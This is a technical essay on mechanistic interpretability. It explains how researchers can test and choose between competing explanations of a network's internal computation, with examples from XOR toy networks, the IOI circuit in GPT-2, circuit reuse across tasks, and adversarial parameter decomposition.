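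An intervention that pushes activations outside their normal range is still a fair test of an explanation meant to cover such extreme states. Someone who plans to steer a model with large changes to its activations needs to know what happens in those states. But an explanation's success or failure at predicting them is weak evidence about its accuracy in normal operation.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

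A mapping between an algorithm and a network can use new coordinates for a layer's activations instead of whole neurons. An alignment map converts the activations into these coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's intermediate values. The researcher swaps those coordinates and converts the result back into activations. She usually trains the map to make the swaps work.

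Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can have a perfect IIA on any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
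4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and compute what the algorithm would do with it. The map can then convert each swap into activations that lead to the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

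Their experiments suggest that such maps can also be found in practice. They trained non-linear maps to align a simple IOI algorithm with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps reached near-perfect IIA even on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't meet the fifth assumption. But in a separate task that involved comparing inputs, one algorithm stayed at about 50% IIA with every kind of map, apparently because the non-linear maps they used were too small.

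With unrestricted maps, IIA can't distinguish between algorithms. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, which amount to rotating the coordinates. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only late in training, and their IIA roughly tracked the model's performance on the task. This makes linear maps more informative than maps that also fit an untrained network.

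Allowing only linear maps rules out some candidates before any experiment. This is justified only if the network stores the relevant values linearly, and other researchers have found features that networks seem to encode in other ways. If the true mechanism uses such features, the restriction excludes it and may leave a false candidate with the best score. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, so a researcher should fix the type of map in advance and try it on a network with random weights. If it scores well there, a high score on the trained network is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

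Testing on new inputs also helps, because a map that has only memorised how to handle particular names makes bad predictions about others. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. But success on new names is not enough. Makelov and colleagues' misleading MLP direction still had its effect on new names, places and sentence templates.

### Ties that no allowed intervention can break

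Some explanations are tied only because nobody has run the right experiment. The two XOR formulas are tied on ten swaps, and an eleventh separates them. Other explanations stay tied because they make the same prediction about every allowed intervention. For example, swapping activations between inputs can never show whether a circuit needs the Tracr connection that carries token positions, but zero ablation can. *ScrubID* (Uyar, 2026) therefore treats a circuit's uniqueness as relative to a stated family of interventions.

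Some explanations would remain tied under any intervention on the activations. In the toy network that outputs $x$, one researcher might say that the third activation carries the signal, with the other two disconnected and dormant, while another might say that the signal lies along the direction halfway between the first two activations. Makelov and colleagues show that after a rotation of the coordinates, that supposedly misleading direction plays the role of the third activation, and the other two rotated axes are disconnected and dormant. Both researchers predict the same output for every change to the three activations. They disagree only about which axes to use, so their explanations are compatible by the criterion in the opening section.

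This equivalence depends on treating the three activations as interchangeable coordinates. In GPT-2, the corresponding rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. A researcher with a reason to keep those parts separate can still reject one of the descriptions.

In a small network, a researcher can compute both candidates' predictions for every allowed intervention and check whether any of them differ. The remaining connections in subcircuit 34 might be separable this way, because the series reports the same scores for them on a few tests but does not prove that they would agree on all others. In a language model, she can only search for an intervention that separates the candidates, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. If she can prove that none exists under her rules, more experiments of the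 same kind cannot distinguish the candidates. She then has to allow other interventions, look for another kind of evidence, or report the candidates together as equally supported.

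## Checking whether the mechanism is reused across prompts and tasks

When interventions on one behaviour leave several candidates standing, a researcher can look at what the network does elsewhere. An explanation fitted to a single task leaves her many free choices about which components to include and how to read them. If the same components also have to account for a second task, some of those choices stop working. (This is the virtue of unification from the earlier table.)

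Suppose a small network has two outputs, one for XOR and one for AND. The OR formula for XOR computes "not both" along the way, and the network could get AND by reversing that value. It could not get AND from the difference formula's intermediate values alone ("a and not b" and "b and not a"), because both are 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), where AND differs. Someone who expects reuse would favour the OR formula. She can also test it by copying the activations of the group that supposedly holds "not both" from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). If both outputs use that group, XOR should change from 1 to 0 and AND from 0 to 1. In a network with only the XOR output, she could check only the first change.

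Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each on one to six logic gates at once, with one output per gate. They expected that training a network on more gates would make it use fewer neurons for each, leaving fewer possible explanations per gate. The average number of valid explanations per gate did fall significantly up to four gates, whether they searched for explanations starting from circuits or from algorithms, but it did not clearly change beyond that.

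The choice of gates may partly explain this. The list seems to have contained four gates and their negations, so any five gates from it include at least one gate and its negation, and a network can get one from the other by flipping a sign in its last step.

The experiment supports the constraint only indirectly, because Méloux and colleagues counted explanations for each gate separately and did not require one explanation to serve several gates. They also held the network's size fixed. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks, but they are also far wider, and extra width steeply increased the number of explanations.

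### One circuit in two tasks

The best-known evidence of reuse in a language model comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). The paper compares IOI with a task called coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. Each coloured-objects prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always preferred the right name on IOI. On coloured objects, it always answered with one of the three colours but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

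In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word and later "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the middle. For IOI, three inhibition heads turn the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a "negative mover" head lowers the score of the word it attends to. For coloured objects, three different heads direct the mover heads towards the right colour. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) are in both.

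The three inhibition heads are also active on coloured objects, but they do not help because they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. If the heads work as they do in IOI, the mover heads should then pay less attention to the wrong colours. The mover heads did so, and accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes.

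That improvement is weaker evidence for reuse than its size suggests, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours. Pointing the negative mover head at wrong answers was bound to help, and this alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative. They alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and their direct effect on the output was too small to explain the gain, so most of it probably came through the mover heads, as the IOI circuit predicts.

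### How much overlap to expect without a shared mechanism

To judge whether 25 shared heads is a lot, a researcher needs to know how many heads two unrelated circuits would share. If each had 30 heads drawn at random from the 384, the average would be

$$\frac{30 \times 30}{384} \approx 2.3$$

This baseline is too low because some heads matter for almost every task. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are useful on any prompt that contains repetition. Suppose 15 such heads belong to every circuit, and the other 15 in each circuit are drawn at random from the remaining 369. Two circuits would share 15 + (15 × 15)/369, or about 15.6 heads on average, which is more than half of each circuit, even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

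Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for two tasks that should need different algorithms. The Greater-Than circuit had 18 components, including MLP layers, and shared three of them with IOI and four with coloured objects. A circuit for recalling capital cities had 16 components and shared four with IOI and four with coloured objects. Randomly drawn circuits would share little more than one component. The extra overlap came mostly from induction heads in Greater-Than and entirely from mover heads in the capitals task. Both circuits overlapped far less with IOI and coloured objects than those two did with each other.

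A better baseline is the overlap with other tasks in the same model that resemble the original task in ways that could produce overlap by themselves. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes prompts that contain the same equations as its arithmetic task but require no calculation. If the circuits for these prompts overlap with the arithmetic circuit as much as a second arithmetic circuit does, the overlap may reflect similar input and provide little evidence about arithmetic.

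Another check is to vary the size of the circuits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter most for arithmetic written as symbols, code and word problems. The overlap between these sets of neurons peaks at a certain circuit size and then declines. If the overlap came from a large pool of general-purpose neurons, it should rise steadily as the circuits grow. But a small group of neurons that matter for every task could also produce a peak, so this check doesn't replace a comparison with unrelated tasks.

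### When the wording of the prompt changes

The usual account of IOI in GPT-2 small has three steps: find the names, drop any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried prompts on which this procedure should fail, such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Anna was happy. Tom gave the keys to". Both names occur twice, so the second step leaves nothing to output. GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name about 89% of the time.

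The table gives the average margin between the right and wrong names.

| Prompt | Full model | Original IOI circuit | Circuit rebuilt for this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit answered the new prompts almost perfectly, but its margins were much larger than the model's. A researcher who scored only correct answers would have missed this discrepancy and seen successful reuse. The ablation caused the larger margins. In the original circuit, only the second "Tom" has a path to the heads that detect repetition, and the ablation replaces signals along all other paths with averages. The repetition of "Anna" therefore never reaches those heads, and the circuit always suppresses "Tom". In the full model, one of the inhibition heads divides its attention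 between the two repeated names.

Nainani and colleagues then restored the paths from the repeated "Anna", which brought the circuit's behaviour closer to the model's. The rebuilt circuits kept all 26 heads and 110 connections of the original, and added 10 connections when the right name occurs twice and 20 when it occurs three times. They started from the original circuit, which makes a high overlap more likely, but path patching on the new prompts picked out the same heads. The results on the new prompts therefore support the choice of heads but contradict the three-step algorithm, at least as a complete account.

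*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. Its method records which components take part and which signals pass between them. A signal is a direction in the residual stream that makes a head attend to a particular word. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, based on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller clusters that followed the wording of the sentence.

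One of GPT-2's mover heads belongs to both clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly", the signal seems to mark the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

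The clusters also depend on the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which uses a different method, reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, prompts with the names in either order share a cluster, while passive sentences form a separate one.

Given these clusters, two explanations that seem to compete may each describe a different family of prompts, and a search over mixed prompts may return a blend of both. A researcher should check for such families before rejecting either explanation. But separate clusters do not prove separate mechanisms, because the circuits for rare and common tokens also looked different, yet they transferred to each other's prompts.

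### Whether shared components do the same work

Two tasks can use the same components for different functions, as GPT-2's mover head suggests. Franco and colleagues found something similar in mGPT, a multilingual model. IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese use many of the same components, but some of the signals are specific to one language.

Two tasks can also use different components that perform the same function. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for IOI with the ten most important for coloured objects. The lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, five of the top IOI heads still acted as mover or negative mover heads on coloured objects. Larger models have more heads that can do the same job, so a low overlap in a large model is weak evidence against a shared algorithm.

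Overlap between circuits can still predict behaviour. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 language models on sums written in numerals and in words. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons that most affected the model's answer, then measured the Jaccard overlap with the numeral circuit.

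| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with numeral circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so the overlaps for all three formats are well above chance. But an overlap of 0.145 means even the English circuits share only about a quarter of their neurons with the numeral circuits.

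The correlations across the 13 models could arise because better models have both higher overlap and higher accuracy, but results within each model help answer this objection. When a model made little use of the numeral circuit on a problem written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. Heavier use made a right answer more likely but did not guarantee it. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the model's uncertainty about its answer was also a good predictor of accuracy. In English it predicted accuracy about as well as circuit use did, and in Spanish and Italian it did better.

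De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what the shared neurons compute. This limits the use of overlap for choosing between explanations, since two rival algorithms for addition that use the same neurons would have the same overlap score.

A transfer test gives more direct evidence because the researcher intervenes on the second task. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the proportion of each letter shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They selected eight heads that accounted for much of this shift. Then they removed the same heads while the model judged which state had more support in sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed".

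Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, from 77.2%. Removing eight heads chosen on reports of this kind lowered it by 15.2 points, and removing random sets of eight from the same layers lowered it by only 0.8, so the number and depth of the removed heads do not explain the 8.2-point drop. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the heads may help weigh evidence or only help produce the answer. Li and colleagues say their test does not distinguish these possibilities.

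Their other results suggest that the answer words matter. Heads selected with the answers "various" and "successful" accounted for 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog", compared with 64% for heads selected using "cat" and "dog". Across 1,024 combinations of symbol order and answer words, a fixed set of heads met strict thresholds for both removing and restoring the effect in only 6% of cases. To find out what the heads do, a researcher could test them on the same reports with different answer words, then on "yes" or "no" questions that don't involve weighing evidence.

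### Mechanisms with only one use

A network may have separate mechanisms for different tasks, so a researcher who requires reuse can reject a true explanation. For example, the network with XOR and AND outputs might compute AND separately and use the difference formula for XOR. A researcher who chose the OR formula because it could serve both outputs would then be wrong, and would find out only by running the swap.

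Merullo and colleagues found a similarly narrow effect in GPT-2 Medium, where a copying head responds too strongly to the word "brown" and causes a large share of the model's errors on coloured objects. An explanation of those errors has to include this head, even though it overresponds mostly to one colour.

A preference for reuse also favours vague explanations. "These heads copy information to the end of the prompt" fits many more tasks than a detailed account of how the model chooses between two names. A researcher who can pick the second task after seeing the candidate explanations can also usually find one that supports the explanation she already prefers. None of the studies in this section tested the preference for reuse on networks with planted mechanisms, so they don't show how often it would select the right explanation.

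Treating reuse as a prediction is safer than requiring it. If a candidate explanation implies that a second task needs the same step, the researcher can specify the components in advance, intervene on them in that task, and count it against the explanation if the predicted effect doesn't appear. If the explanation implies nothing about the second task, a lack of reuse there is no reason to reject it. To choose between explanations that involve the same components but different algorithms, she needs inputs on which the algorithms give different results, such as the prompts in which both names occur twice.

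## Checking the explanation against the weights

All the tests so far compare candidates by running the network. A researcher can also examine the weights, which apply to every input, including those she never tries. She might require any of three things from an explanation:

- The connections it names exist in the weights.
- She can derive it from the weights without running the network on data.
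- The parts it names add up to the weights.

### Whether the connections exist

Suppose one researcher claims that a neuron in the first layer of an XOR network holds "a or b", and another claims that it holds "a but not b". If the neuron's weights from a and b are both positive, and its nonlinear function never decreases (as with tanh), its activation on (1, 0) must lie between its activations on (0, 0) and (1, 1). But "a but not b" is 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on the other two, and no single cut-off on the activation can separate them that way. We can therefore rule out the second claim from the weights without running the network. The weights don't establish the first claim, because with a higher cut-off the same neuron might represent "a and b".

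In a transformer, nearly every component can influence every later one through the residual stream, so the question is how strong a connection is. An attention head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. The first two set how strongly position $t$ attends to position $s$, and the other two determine what the head copies from $s$:

$$\text{score}_{t,s} = x_t^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_s \qquad\qquad \text{copied}_s = (W_O W_V)\, x_s$$

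These formulas leave out rescaling and the handling of word order. The four matrices affect the result only through the two products in brackets, so a researcher should examine the products rather than the separate matrices. For example, if a head in the IOI circuit copies names into the answer, its output-value product should turn the direction for "Anna" into one that raises the score of "Anna". The explanation is wrong about that head if the product doesn't do this, but even a head that passes might never attend to the name. The researcher also has to know which direction represents "Anna" at that layer, and usually learns this from activations, so the check usually needs data too.

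The weights also don't determine which coordinate system to use. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the weights from the input to the three activations are (1, 0, 1), and the weights from the activations to the output are (0, 2, 1). Multiplying the two weights for each activation gives 0, 0 and 1, so the whole signal seems to pass through the third. But along the misleading direction, halfway between the first two activations, the incoming weight is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the outgoing weight is $2/\sqrt{2}$, so their product is also 1.

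### Deriving the computation without data

Ordinary MLP layers are hard to read from their weights because each neuron's nonlinear function responds differently to different inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid this by using layers that multiply two weighted sums:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If we pick any direction in the layer's output, the amount of output along it is $x^\top B x$, where $B$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. A standard procedure, eigendecomposition, then rewrites this as

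$$x^\top B x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each $q_i$ is an input direction, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly it affects the output.

XOR makes a good example. A bilinear layer without constant terms computes it exactly if

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x^\top B x = (a - b)^2$$

No other $B$ works, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) fix the two diagonal entries at 1, and (1, 1) then fixes the others at −1. The eigendecomposition has one nonzero term, the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ with $\lambda = 2$. Two such networks might use very different neurons, but a researcher who works from $B$ will describe them the same way.

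In toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, Pearce and colleagues found that $B$ often has only a few important directions and that people could interpret them. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), reports that training with added noise or a penalty on large weights made the directions easier to interpret.

The method determines what the layer computes but not how to divide that computation into parts. The XOR matrix also represents $a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$, which has three terms. Eigendecomposition gives the single term $(a - b)^2$ because it requires the directions to be at right angles, the same convention that makes PCA repeatable. A method that uses only weights can also highlight a direction that real inputs rarely take.

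### Splitting the weights into parts

Explanations whose parts add up to the weights are easy to find. The 2×2 identity matrix equals both $e_1 e_1^\top + e_2 e_2^\top$, using the axes from the earlier example of two SAEs that describe one plane, and $f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top$, using those axes rotated by 60 degrees. Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of parts. Researchers who use it therefore also ask that the network need only a few of the parts on any one input.

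Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They suggest that a network may store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons and layers, but that one vector in the space of all its weights implements it. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact. They train a set of such vectors to meet three requirements: the vectors must add up to the weights, the few that matter most on an input must reproduce the output, and each must be as simple as possible. The first requirement is there because networks with different weights can behave identically, so parts that only match the behaviour might describe some other network.

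The method recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy networks. One computes more functions than it has neurons, and another spreads each function over several layers. But the method uses gradients to estimate which parts matter, and the researcher has to choose in advance how many parts to keep.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) removed both limitations. It trains a second network to predict each part's causal importance, from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means removing some or all of the part should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means the whole part must be kept to preserve the output. During training, the method shrinks the unimportant parts by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. It also makes each part a rank-one matrix $u v^\top$, which reads a single direction $v$ from its input and writes a single direction $u$.

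*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied this method to small transformers and recovered the expected two-step circuit for continuing a repeated sequence. In GPT-2 small, removing one or two parts made the model much less likely to give "golf" as Tiger Woods's sport but had little effect on its answers about unrelated facts. The paper notes that it is hard to know the correct decomposition even for toy transformers.

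Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model. Half of them work at Goodfire, and they call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave over. On each input, the method multiplies part $c$ by

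$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $g_c$ is the part's importance and $r_c$ is any number between 0 and 1. A fully important part therefore stays whole, and an unimportant one can be anywhere between absent and whole. The training minimises five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Changes in the output when $r$ is random | 0.5 |
| Adversarial removal | Changes in the output when an optimiser picks the most damaging $r$ it can find | 0.5 |
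| Importance | Needing many parts on an input | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Parts that the network needs on many inputs | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | A large $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

The loss weights can't be compared with one another because the losses are on very different scales. The frequency loss is included because two unrelated mechanisms that share a read or write direction can add up to a single rank-one part, and the importance loss alone doesn't favor separating them. One part that the network needs half the time adds more to the frequency loss than two parts that it needs a quarter of the time each.

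### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking that the output stays the same is too weak a test, though it would be simpler. Bushnaq and colleagues show why with a decomposition that passes this test but is really a lookup table. It has one part for each input in the training data, which produces the right output on that input and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more part, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes the total equal the real weights.

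For example, the smallest possible network might multiply its input by a weight of 2, and its data might contain only the inputs 1 and 3. Part A has a weight of 2 and handles the input 1. Part B also has a weight of 2 and handles the input 3. Part C has a weight of −2, which brings the total to 2. On the input 1, the correct output is 2.

| Parts left in place | Total weight | Output on the input 1 |
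|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |

The lookup table works when a researcher keeps every part or removes all the unimportant ones, and fails only when the researcher removes B or C alone. The rule that unneeded parts must be removable in any combination therefore excludes it, even though it adds up to the weights and needs only one part per input.

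The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts their language model uses to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown". When the parts only had to work with everything else removed, six were enough, and the same six also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But when an adversary switched other parts back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that had to withstand the adversary kept about 150 parts. The six can produce "her", but they don't suppress the routes that lead to other words. A researcher who checked only whether the six were faithful in isolation and worked on a second prompt would have accepted them.

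### What the decomposition of a language model found

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to 38,912 parts. Of these, 9,972 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position.

A model that keeps only the parts with any importance predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. If the model keeps all the parts and leaves out only the remainder, it matches the original at about 82% of its training.

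Some parts span several attention heads, which conflicts with the usual choice of heads as units. One head in the second layer looks like a standard "previous token head", which attends mostly to the token just before. But the strongest pair of query and key parts in that layer produces this behaviour in several heads. The weights suggest this because the pair interacts most strongly at short distances, although the researchers took a sign (positive or negative) from data. When they removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other query parts had little effect. An explanation that attributes this behaviour to a single head is therefore incomplete.

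The number of parts also seems to depend less on the researcher's choice of size than the number of features does. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what an MLP layer computes. Wider transcoders tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, and the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the width. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts (by a slightly different count) whether it had room for half as many parts as in the main run or four times as many.

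They also counted how often a feature or part in a small decomposition had more than one match in a decomposition with eight times the capacity. This happened for 57% of features in one type of transcoder and 2.7% of VPD parts. The VPD figure is less impressive than it looks, because VPD parts from different runs often match poorly, and parts with no match can't count as having more than one.

When VPD was run with different random seeds, the average similarity between a part's vector and its best match in another run was 0.52 for read vectors and 0.48 for write vectors. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type, but transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored only 0.44 and 0.35. Whole VPD parts scored 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained parts. Their score is low partly because a whole part's similarity is the product of the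 similarities of its two vectors. Even so, two analysts who run VPD with different seeds will disagree about many of the parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds. That is reasonable if the aim is one workable description. But it means that even this long list of requirements, applied to known weights, may leave many candidates.

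They also edited the model by hand to test whether they understood one part, which responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They replaced its write vector with one that favours the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They say they picked this example because it looked easy. A standard fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The edit supports their account of when the part is active, but a rival decomposition with a similar part would have passed the same test.

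### How much removal the parts can withstand

Removing some combinations of VPD's unimportant parts changes the model's predictions. The table shows how far the predictions moved when an adversary had more steps to search for a damaging combination. KL divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they are identical.

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
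|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Within 320 steps, the adversary destroyed the model's predictions by removing only parts that the decomposition labels as unnecessary. It had to use the same removal strengths on all 128 texts in a batch, so the failure is less likely to come from a combination tailored to one text.

But Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness. When a network packs many mechanisms into few neurons, the unused ones still add a little noise. Suppose 100 unused mechanisms each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some output, with random signs. Their total will typically be about 0.1 or −0.1. If an adversary removes all the negative ones, the total will be about 0.5. A rule that rejects every decomposition that fails this way could therefore reject the true one.

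They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which removals someone might realistically perform. This is sensible for editing but less satisfactory for deciding between explanations, because whether a mechanism is real does not depend on what an engineer plans to do. Two researchers should at least agree on the adversary before comparing decompositions.

### Choices that remain with the researcher

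The weight on the importance loss needs the most care. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, too many parts are active at once. The network itself doesn't determine the right value. The comparison across seeds kept these settings constant, so analysts who also chose their own settings would probably agree even less.

The rank-one form is another choice. A mechanism that reads two directions together has to appear as at least two parts, and someone must group them afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with a clustering method whose main setting they say they did not tune carefully. They also have no general measure of how simple a computation is, and describe their penalties as stand-ins for one. (Which kind of description length to minimise is a question for the section on simplicity.)

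Fully removing a part of the weights sets its contribution to zero, so their method implicitly chooses a replacement value for ablated activations, although they present not needing one as an advantage. A part that supplies a near-constant signal will therefore count as important, just as the connection for token positions does in the Tracr model under zero ablation.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to narrow the choice instead. They tie each part of a weight matrix to one feature of the kind an SAE learns, and the part is active only when the feature is. They gave a language model four texts that activate one part and one text that activates a different part, and tested whether it could pick out the odd one. It succeeded 62% of the time with their parts of a matrix in Gemma-2-2B and 20% of the time, which is chance, with VPD's. These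 results come from the developers of a rival method, and VPD is sensitive to tuning, but they still give some reason to doubt that VPD works on larger models.

Their solution gives up some of what made the weights useful. The parts must reproduce the matrix's output on real inputs, but they don't have to add up to the matrix. Cao and colleagues also dropped the training that makes parts removable in many combinations, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. The parts also depend on learned features, and such features change with the random seed.

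Of these requirements, consistency with the network's weights gives the clearest reason to reject an explanation. Removability also helps show whether an explanation is true, because it tests whether the network depends on the parts the explanation omits. The rank-one form and the loss weights mainly reflect how the researcher wants the explanation to look, unless there is evidence that training produces mechanisms of that shape.

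### Known wiring and readable weights

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studies 50 trained copies of flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Before training, a map of the fly's brain is used to fix which of the model's 64 cell types connect to which. Training then sets the remaining 734 numbers, most of which are connection strengths.

Dhawan searched each of the 50 copies for a small set of cell types that keeps its motion-detecting cells tuned to the right directions. Each search started from the same 21 types, and 25 succeeded after adding 3 to 15 more. One cell type, Mi1, appeared in every successful set and another in 23, but the rest varied. The copies also relied on the motion-detecting cells to different degrees. Silencing these cells destroyed most of the tested behaviour in 40 copies but left it largely intact in two.

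The result shows that knowing the wiring is not enough to identify the circuit. It does not show that one network has many explanations, because these are different networks with different strengths. A single copy may also have more than one explanation, though. When Dhawan pruned six of the successful sets down to individual connections, the numerical differences were too small to settle 455 of the 615 steps, so another run might have ended with different connections. The test was also lenient. Only two of the six sets of cell types still passed when Dhawan required the cells to respond with roughly their normal strength.

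A researcher who is free to choose the network can avoid some of these problems by training one with readable weights. Two options are bilinear layers and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers from 2025, in which training holds most weights at zero so that each component has few connections to trace. Readability can be a good reason to build or deploy such a model, but it doesn't help choose between explanations of an existing one, because the readable network may have learned a different mechanism for the same behaviour. Anyone using the readable network as evidence about the ordinary one first has to show that the two work the same way, and whether they do may depend on the level of detail, as it did for Sheng and Fu.

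## Using the network's training history

Two explanations can fit the same finished network but predict different training histories. They may differ on which parts formed first, or on what would happen if a researcher blocked a part while the network was learning. She can check these predictions using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

The two formulas for XOR show how this could work. Suppose training builds one intermediate value before the other, and the output depends only on the first until the second forms. The half-trained network should then make different mistakes depending on which formula it is learning.

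| Formula | Value that forms first | Outputs on (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | Wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | a or b | 0, 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1) |
| OR | not both | 1, 1, 1, 0 | (0, 0) |
| Difference | a but not b | 0, 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) |
| Difference | b but not a | 0, 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |

A checkpoint that fails only on (1, 1) would favour the OR formula, and one that fails only on (0, 1) would favour the difference formula. But both values might form at once, or the network might start with one formula and end with the other. A set of weights computes the same thing whatever its history, so a researcher can't use an explanation of the final network to predict anything about earlier checkpoints without an assumption about how training builds mechanisms. If the prediction fails, that assumption may be wrong rather than the explanation.

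With that caution, she can proceed as follows:

1. From each candidate, derive a measure of how far its mechanism has formed, which she can compute at any checkpoint.
2. Write down which measure should rise first, and whether it should rise before the behaviour appears.
3. Compute the measures on closely spaced checkpoints, ideally from several training runs.
4. Restart training from a checkpoint with one change that should affect only one candidate's mechanism. Compare the result with an unchanged run and with a run that has an equally large but irrelevant change.

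Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call the last step a forked-run experiment.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The best-known study of this kind is about induction heads. Once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, an induction head raises the score of "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. In an ordinary transformer, an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the one after it.

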